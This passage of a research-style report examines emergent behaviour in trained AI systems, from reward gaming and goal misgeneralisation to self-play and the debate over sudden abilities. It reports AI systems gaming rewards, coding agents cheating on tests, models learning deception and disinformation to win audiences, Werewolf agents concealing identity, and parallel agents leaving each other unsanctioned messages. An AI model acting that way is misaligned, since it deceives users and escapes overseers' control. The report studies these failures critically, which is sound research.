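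| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, low in some new situations | No | An agent trained to collect a coin runs past it |

The top two rows differ in the designer's intentions, which the simulator doesn't contain. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put such solutions on a spectrum. Move 37, an unexpected and very strong move by the Go program AlphaGo, is at the good end. At the other end, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. They say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds, and box surfing is a good example of a case in the middle.

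**Specification gaming** requires a flawed reward. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers added points for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The bottom row of the plain-bonus table shows this kind of behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a substitute reward as unhackable if increasing its expected return can never reduce the expected return under the true reward. The plain bonus is hackable because going back and forth earns more than finishing.

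Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, for language models. In several of these worlds the agent earns an observed reward, while the experimenters keep a hidden score of what they really want. Each model played 100 episodes, and the prompts did not explain the aim or the rewards. These are some of the averages:

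| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In Tomato Watering, an agent can earn reward by making dry tomatoes look watered, and the gap between 13.26 and 3.41 is consistent with this. The other results are less clear than the paper suggests. In Absent Supervisor, the models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there to penalise them. The best possible score was about 40 on both measures, so they were losing reward as well as breaking the rule. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, but Qwen earned more observed reward by going round the track properly, so GPT-5-mini was not gaming the reward very well.

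Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to too little exploration. In their account, a language model starts out competent enough to find a behaviour that earns reward, then repeats it and doesn't discover the safer alternative. Changing the prompts and how strongly training encouraged varied actions did not fix this. Here too, what the agent happened to try early on helped determine which policy it learned.

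Language models that write code have the same problem, because they are usually rewarded for passing a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that an agent can look for the official fix in the project files instead of working it out, and that training reinforces this just as it would a real solution. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, the exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. It rightly warns against generalising from one pair of models.

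A stricter measure uses tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used such tasks on models that had first gone through character training, which is meant to give a model stable good values. Despite this training, the models cheated on new tasks after reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. Such habits can also spread well beyond the narrow task on which a model learned them.

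**Goal misgeneralisation** can happen even if the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

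"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to go right and miss the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and its agent could find coins anywhere.

An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

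When several goals would earn an agent the same reward in training, it is hard to predict which one it will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated this in a simpler maze, most agents also chose the gem. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line. The agents had apparently learned to look for red or for green, which neither "colour" nor "shape" describes well.

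Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, carried out the most systematic study so far. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and most with two targets in succession. They then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 kinds of test maze, which covered every pair from 24 objects. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

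probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly orderly preferences about objects they had never had to choose between in training. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, contrary to what the 89 per cent result suggests.

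Swapping the order of two training stages could also change the agents' final preferences considerably. Agents continued to value features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If both targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. The objective used in the last stage of training therefore does not fully explain the agents' preferences, at least for small networks in 8-by-8 mazes.

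Competition can be part of the remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) lets an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels in which the agent has high regret, where

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

An agent that always goes to the usual place has almost no regret in ordinary levels but a lot in levels where the reward is elsewhere, so the adversary shows it more of the latter. In a maze game where the cheese was nearly always in the corner, agents trained this way learned to find the cheese when only 1 per cent of the available levels had it elsewhere. Agents trained on the levels at their natural frequency still learned to go to the corner. The adversary can only choose from the available levels, so someone still has to supply a few where the reward is not in the usual place.

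### Whether agents pursue reward

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

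Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective, and the resulting network may itself search for actions that score well on an objective of its own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, its objective the mesa-objective, and the training objective the base objective. Training tests only behaviour, so a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective in every training situation scores just as well as the base objective itself. In new situations, the network's actions follow from the mesa-objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all doors are red may learn to seek either doors or red things, and only a maze with a blue door would show which.

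Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the designer wants, and its failure leads to specification gaming. Inner alignment is the separate problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Goal misgeneralisation resembles an inner alignment failure, but it can occur without an internal search. A CoinRun agent, for example, may only have a strong habit of moving right. The orderly preferences in Brown and Young's mazes don't establish whether those agents search internally, since they show what the agents chose and not how.

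Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward is not a goal at all. Policy-gradient methods use reward only to set how strongly an action is reinforced. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, which are probably about rubbish and bins. An agent that understood the button would have no particular reason to seize it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, and predicts that trained agents will not in general have this preference.

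*Risks from Learned Optimization* already contained much of the basic idea, as one of its authors pointed out in reply. The disagreement is about what to do with it. Hubinger and colleagues treat the reward as a target and ask how to make the network's own goal agree with it. Turner treats the reward as a tool for shaping the agent, so even the best reward need not perfectly describe what anyone wants. On his view, a designer should ask which habits a reward will strengthen instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

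Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that training does select for policies with high reward. If a network understands its situation well, a policy such as "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" should outperform one that just tries to complete the task. Suppose the robot's camera sometimes also gives reward for rubbish pushed under a carpet. A robot that aims for what the camera rewards will then get slightly more reward than one that aims to clear the rubbish, and training should gradually favour it. Christiano argued that only a perfect match between reward and task would remove this advantage, and perfect matches are rare.

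Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that always goes with it. Evolution selected for the number of descendants and produced people who care about food, love and their friends. Christiano considers the comparison with evolution weak, because human desires may come from something other than a process like reinforcement learning. Steve Byrnes proposed a more modest conclusion, that an agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward. The argument seems to support no more than that. If an agent learns to value the task early and never tries the carpet, training has nothing to correct, but a designer can't count on this happening.

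Another, more practical objection is that well-trained agents behave much like reward maximisers in training, whatever goes on inside them. The racing drones slowed down once their rival had crashed and the points for leading were safe, as someone calculating the reward would have predicted. Asking what would earn the most reward is therefore a good way to predict what agents will do in the situations they trained on, and Turner agrees that it helps find possible failures. It predicts less well where several policies tie for the highest reward, where the best policy is hard to discover, or where the situation is new.

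CoinRun offers a small piece of evidence about how an agent's estimate of reward relates to its behaviour. The agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, away from the positions its critic rated highest. So this agent was following neither its own estimate of reward nor the reward itself.

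That agent had no concept of reward for training to strengthen. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, and Turner says in the essay that he had not analysed that case.

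## Language models trained in competition and in parallel

The hide-and-seek agents learned everything they knew about forts by playing in the arena. Before a language model plays its first game, it has already been through pretraining, its initial training on human text, which includes poker manuals, sales advice and many stories about people who bluff. If the model bluffs after training on a card game, it may have learned to bluff from the game, or the training may only have made it more likely to use something it had already learned from the text.

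The second explanation is quite likely. The seekers had to discover the use of ramps by chance before training could reinforce it, but a language model might work out the odds of a bet in one game out of 20 before any training on the games, and a few hundred updates could make it do so consistently. Training is therefore much faster, but a skill that the reward does not specify is weaker evidence of invention in a language model than in the seekers.

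### What selection adds to recall

Core War, a game in which programs called warriors compete, gives some idea of how well a model can do by recall alone. Its programming language, Redcode, is rare in training text. Kumar and colleagues first asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write warriors without evolving them. On average, each warrior beat 1.7 per cent of the human-written programs. Generating eight and keeping the best produced a set that together could beat 22.1 per cent. Evolving a separate warrior against each human program raised this to 89.1 per cent.

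The model's parameters stayed fixed, and it received no battle results. Those results affected the process only by determining which programs were kept and edited further. Larger models made no clear difference in preliminary tests, which also suggests that the programs improved mostly because of selection.

These strategies were not necessarily new. Human players have long used bombing (scattering instructions that stop any program that runs them) and replication (copying a program to other parts of memory), and each prompt included a short Redcode manual and an example warrior. One evolved warrior combined bombing and replication, and another beat 80 per cent of the human-written programs. The model seems to have supplied familiar parts, while selection kept the versions and combinations that worked.

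The scoring rule divided a fixed number of points at each step among the warriors still running. The most successful warriors tended to split into many threads, which are parallel copies of a running process, because an opponent has to stop every thread to eliminate a warrior. This behaviour is emergent because the score has no term for threads. But Kumar and colleagues' search method sorted warriors by number of threads and use of memory, and kept the best of each kind. The designers had therefore chosen to explore different thread counts, although they did not specify how many threads to use. Without this sorting, the warriors scored much worse.

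Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a warrior's strength from its code, without running any battles. A simple statistical model accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in how many human-written programs a warrior could beat or tie. That is a lot for a game in which a small change to the code can reverse a result.

### One round of self-play

Self-play changes the language model itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three text games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker with three cards. A round of Kuhn poker works like this:

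1. The game program gives the model a text with the rules, its role as first or second player, its card and the betting so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and then a move. The program carries out the move and ignores the reasoning.
3. The same network takes the other role, with the other player's card, and replies.
4. When the game ends, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1. A draw gives both players 0.
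5. The algorithm subtracts the average result for that role in that game. What remains is the advantage.
6. The update makes everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely, including the reasoning.

The fifth step corrects for unequal roles. If the first player in noughts and crosses has an average reward of 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.7 and the second player 1.3, because winning from the weaker position is a better sign of good play.

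Because one network plays both sides, its total reward is zero in every game, however well it plays. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GameSmith* that training therefore treats each role in turn as the learner and the opponent's moves as part of the environment.

When Liu and colleagues left out the subtraction, the model stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than the move, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With the subtraction, it kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

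Both versions had the same objective. Li and colleagues point out that subtracting an average that doesn't depend on the player's actions changes how much the update varies from batch to batch, but not its expected direction. So whether the model reasoned at all seems to have depended on how noisy the updates were, rather than on the reward.

### From games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the games had taught anything useful elsewhere. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge, although the games had included no problems of this kind. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are the average scores:

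| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The smallest model reached 43.4 with training on poker alone. Self-play did better than training against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against random players, and the learner improved for a while and then stalled against either of two fixed language models.

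Liu and colleagues add that the learner's win rate against one of these fixed opponents, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while in self-play it stayed between 50 and 53 per cent. They interpret the rise as a sign that the learner was exploiting its opponent instead of continuing to learn. But a win rate also rises when a player improves, and it can stay near 50 per cent when there is little progress, as it did in the tile-painting game, so the benchmark scores are better evidence for self-play.

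It is less certain what the models learned. The first three in the table gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the other two, which had already been trained further in following instructions or in reasoning, gained 2 points or less. This pattern fits better with the games bringing out abilities that other kinds of training also bring out than with the games teaching new ways of thinking, which might be expected to help those two models more.

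Some of the improvement may simply come from learning to finish an answer in the required form, which would help with all these games and with mathematics tests too. Before training, the smallest model won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. A model that does worse than random play is probably failing to give valid moves. At Pig Dice, a dice game not used in training, the same model went from winning 0.2 per cent of games to more than 97 per cent after training on any one of the three games.

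To look for skills that carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had another language model label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that competition forces models to discover such patterns. The reward does not specify either method, but "discover" is too strong, because both are in ordinary textbooks and were almost certainly in the pretraining data.

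A later study gives further reason for caution. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with SPIRAL's published code, and its score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50 to 45 per cent. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, but Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent on the same test.

Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning cannot distinguish general reasoning from rules that work only in one game, such as "King beats Queen". Their method changes the advantage to

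A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where φ is a rating of how abstract the model's reasoning is, and ψ is a rating of whether the reasoning develops over the game. GPT-4 supplies both. With this change, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, rose from 10 to 20 per cent. That is three more problems. The method may well be an improvement, but it also makes abstract reasoning part of what training rewards, so the reasoning no longer counts as emergent.

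Li and colleagues separated the effect of the games from the effect of competing in them. They had language models write 26 new zero-sum games, with the code that assigns the reward fixed in advance. A second model then wrote each game again from the same description, and they rejected the game if the two versions disagreed about who had won. Before any self-play, the learner imitated a larger model playing these games. Its average scores on 13 benchmarks were as follows:

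| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation of the larger model on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation of the larger model on reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| Imitation of the larger model on the wider set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Self-play added 2.4 of the 19.4 points, and the same amount of ordinary reasoning data did as well as SPIRAL's three games. This shows that a model can get most of the benefit without competing. It doesn't prove that self-play is weak, since imitation may have already produced gains that self-play could have produced alone.

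### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a single model by having it play every participant in a conversation. Some of the training used SOTOPIA, a collection of scenes between two characters whose goals conflict. In one, a grower wants to sell apples at $2.00 a pound and a shopkeeper wants to pay $1.50. After each scene, GPT-5 scored both characters on seven criteria, including how far they achieved their goals, whether they followed social rules and how the scene affected their relationship.

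Jiang and colleagues then tested the trained model on qualities that were not among the criteria, such as empathy and willingness to compromise. It improved more on these qualities than on the criteria, and most on willingness to compromise. As the grower, it offered $1.80 for a bulk order, with delivery included. In another scene, it suggested fried chicken that night and promised a salad bar the next day.

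They present this as collaboration that emerges from competition. Compromise was not itself one of the seven criteria, but these scenes are not zero-sum. A deal at $1.80 gives each side part of what it wants and protects their relationship, which earned points separately. Compromise was therefore close to the best way to score well, and someone who had read the criteria could have guessed that.

Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities, is more purely competitive. Only the werewolves know who the werewolves are, and after each round the players vote to eliminate someone. The werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers. In training, winners received a reward of 1 and losers 0, minus a quarter for anyone eliminated early. Using the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55 to 72 per cent.

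Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59 per cent of cases and manipulated the vote in 43 per cent, compared with 35 and 26 per cent for those who were eliminated. These figures compare survivors with eliminated players, not models before and after training, so they show that concealment is associated with survival but not that self-play produced it. Before self-play, the model had learned from games between human experts, who conceal their identity when they are werewolves. The model probably learned concealment by imitating them and then practised it in self-play.

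Training on the result alone did not work. One side always wins at Werewolf, even if both talk nonsense, so the update can reinforce nonsense. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each utterance was natural, showed some reasoning and had the right format. They withheld credit from utterances that failed, and stopped training when too many failed. Without such measures, training easily broke down into specification gaming. The agents in Generals.io could learn from victory alone because the game accepts only legal moves, but in conversation a model can write anything, including its own instructions repeated back.

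### Competing for an audience

Customers decide who wins in a market and voters decide who wins an election, but they may not be able to check what they are told. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from such an audience. The title refers to competitive success that comes from sacrificing honesty or safety.

The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Their prompts included instructions to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and chose one of the messages.

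El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The simpler method trained a model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought. They applied both methods to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, and tested the models on 1,024 new sources for each task.

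After training with text feedback, Llama beat its earlier self in 55.9 per cent of sales contests, 54.9 per cent of elections and 52.4 per cent of contests for likes. The figures for Qwen were 50.5, 53.0 and 57.5 per cent. Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for objectionable content. This is the share of messages in which it found some:

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
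|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten shares rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78.

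El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make small changes look large. In the most striking case, Qwen's disinformation rose 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The 14 per cent rise in Llama's misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. Their summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, although these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

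The measures are rough. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim that was not explicitly in the source. This test catches the invented death toll, but it would miss a false statement without numbers and could count a correct calculation as disinformation. For populism, GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "take back", which may be divisive without being deceptive. When people reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's answers to each question, they agreed with 18 on four questions and 16 on the question about unsafe acts.

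Training also made Llama's product descriptions more persuasive to real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the one written after training in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. But this doesn't show that false claims made the descriptions more persuasive. Training Qwen with the simpler method raised its misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent but barely changed its sales.

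Changing the description of the audience changed some of the side effects of training. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The objective was still to write the message that the audience would choose, and the models again learned to win more often. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but on average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

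Deception emerged here because training rewarded only the audience's choice, even though the prompt told the models to stay faithful to the source. The audience saw the two messages but not the source, so it was unlikely to notice an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognise false claims and punish them.

The experiment also contains less competition than its title suggests. Both messages came from the same model, the audience stayed the same and the model trained on the data only once, so neither side had to respond to anything new the other had learned. There was no autocurriculum of the kind seen in hide-and-seek. The results are therefore evidence about training on an audience's approval, which would carry the same risk for any developer, with or without a rival.

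### Agents trained in parallel

Agents can also affect one another when they are not competing. Between May and July 2026, during training runs and later tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other messages, and some worked on problems that did not help with their own task. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the messages began as a generalisation from other training, in which agents learn to work together. It adds that training had reinforced related misconduct, which may have contributed. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI reports no controlled comparison, such as the same training without the cooperative tasks. The habit could also have come from pretraining, since human text often describes people leaving notes for one another, or from the advantages of sharing work.

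## Is emergence a general feature of large-scale training?

OpenAI's agents left each other messages although they had no opponent, so competition is not the only source of behaviour that nobody planned. There is a general argument for expecting such behaviour from any large training run:

- Designers write an architecture (the layout of the network) and an objective, and choose the data or the environment.
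- Optimisation finds everything else.
- More scale, meaning larger networks, more data or more computation, lets optimisation find more.
- Trained systems should therefore show behaviours that their objectives do not name, and larger systems should show more of them.

CSET defends a weak version of the claim, that emergence is the rule in deep learning. Engineers build cars and most software from parts that they can change one at a time with predictable results. A language model, by contrast, acquires facts like "apples grow on trees" through training, without anyone entering them.

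Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the stronger claim in 2022 that machine learning systems have changed in kind as they grew and will do so again. His essay series, *More Is Different for AI*, takes its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how adding more of the same can produce something different in kind. If Steinhardt is right, some important failures may not appear in any existing system, and may develop too quickly for people to wait until they see them before acting.

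The weak version is about where behaviours come from, and the strong version is about whether people can predict them. The hiders' running away, for example, satisfies only the weak version.

### How much the designers supply

Nobody sets a network's parameters by hand, but people design much of the "data or the environment". The hide-and-seek environment included the lock and the head start, and a language model's training data includes an enormous amount of writing by people who already had the skills in question.

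The sense of "emergent" used in this report excludes almost nothing in pretraining. The objective is to predict the next word, which doesn't specify any ability, so translation, arithmetic and spelling all count as emergent. Jason Wei, a researcher who helped to popularise the term, argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such abilities are notable partly because the objective doesn't specify them. But text contains sums, and a model that can add will predict the digits after an equals sign better than one that can't, so training on that text rewards addition directly.

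Developers also keep training a model after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this later training can change results substantially without any more pretraining computation, so models with similar amounts of computation vary widely.

### Luck and size

Optimisation doesn't find the same things every time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, a string of numbers starts to repeat, and the model has to continue it by looking back at the first copy.

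All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this ability. At smaller sizes, some models learned it and others never did, depending on the random seed. The seed also affected when models learned it, although larger models learned it earlier on average. So scale helps optimisation find more, but a small model with the same design may not learn the ability.

"Scale" covers several quantities, including parameter count and computation, and the model size at which an ability appears can vary. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the scale at which various abilities first appeared. On one broad set of exam questions, Gopher did better than random guessing at 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla did so at 70 billion with a similar amount of computation. Better data can also lower the threshold.

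A good example is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. According to Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), this made models worse at school mathematics problems below a certain scale and much better above it. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 100 billion parameters. That threshold depended on the training methods of 2022. Developers have since trained far smaller models to reason in writing, including the 4-billion-parameter model that improved at mathematics after playing text games.

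### Sudden abilities: the case for

The best-known evidence for the strong version of the claim comes from Wei and colleagues, who collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose. The ability to do three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model.

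A flat trend in performance can mislead experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

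### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each digit right with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If errors in different digits are independent, the probability of getting all L digits right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

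An invented family of five models shows the effect. Each model is several times larger than the one before, and each gets 20 percentage points more of its digits right:

| Model | Each digit right | Average number of wrong digits in three | All three digits right | All ten digits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 2.55 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| B | 35% | 1.95 | 4.3% | Under 0.01% |
| C | 55% | 1.35 | 16.6% | 0.3% |
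| D | 75% | 0.75 | 42.2% | 5.6% |
| E | 95% | 0.15 | 85.7% | 59.9% |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount at every step. The share of correct three-digit answers barely rises at first, then climbs steeply. For ten-digit answers, the share stays near zero until the last step.

The same calculation also works in reverse on the real scores for three-digit addition, which rose from 1 to 8 to 80 per cent as the models grew. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the models would have got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of individual digits right, which looks much more like steady improvement. These figures are only illustrative, because some answers have four digits and a forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong.

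A small test makes the jump look even sharper. Model A gets about one answer in 300 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about seven times in ten, and a researcher would probably report that it could not add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked these ideas on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong digits, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. By choosing a sharp enough score, they also produced apparent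 jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

The article drew attention outside the field. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 findings as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". That description goes too far, because Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could make gradual progress look like a jump, and had shown that their models' predictions improved at sizes where the final scores were still flat.

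### What the scoring argument leaves standing

Wei replied that whole answers are what matter, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. Wei is right about the value of the ability, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute, but the reply doesn't answer their claim about prediction. If the share of correct digits rises smoothly, a developer might be able to forecast when whole answers will become reliable, even if users see a sharp change.

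Smoother scores can also measure the wrong thing. For example, if the correct answer is 9,378, counting wrong digits gives 1,378 and 9,379 the same score, although 9,379 is much closer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a similar error count on a word-unscrambling task. The count didn't separate easy questions from hard ones well, and it was only weakly related to how many words the models got completely right.

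Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a model can improve this score without learning anything about the questions. For example, suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over four options. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores half that, 0.75, even though neither uses the question.

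Some jumps also remain when researchers change the score. Wei points to a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where even the smooth measure of prediction error has a large kink. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some discontinuities remain even with continuous scores and single-step predictions.

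Tasks that small networks cannot do in principle provide a different kind of evidence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing how the task is scored cannot remove this threshold. But a designer could work out the threshold beforehand, so it is evidence for sudden change but not for unpredictability.

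Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden changes within single training runs. On the repetition task, the probability a model gave the correct next number stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This doesn't by itself show that the improvement was sudden, because a hundredfold rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly show on their graph.

Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence from inside the models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier words affect the next prediction. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the copy of the model from just before it, which restored most of the missing performance. In an artificial task with a known correct pattern, the prediction error stayed level for long periods and fell sharply as heads learned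 each part of the pattern. When the researchers gave the network the pattern from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

Both sides were therefore right about some cases. All-or-nothing scoring creates many of the published jumps, but networks do sometimes acquire a component abruptly, and the abilities that depend on it appear at the same time.

### Forecasting abilities

The strong version depends on what people can predict. When Wei wrote the reply to critics, developers could forecast some of GPT-4's prediction errors from models with less than a thousandth of its computation, but could not forecast some other behaviours even from models with half its computation. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that researchers could use smooth measures to predict exact answers in advance. CSET describes a similarly mixed record for human forecasters. In a competition that Steinhardt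 organised in 2021, researchers badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, but their next round of predictions was much more accurate.

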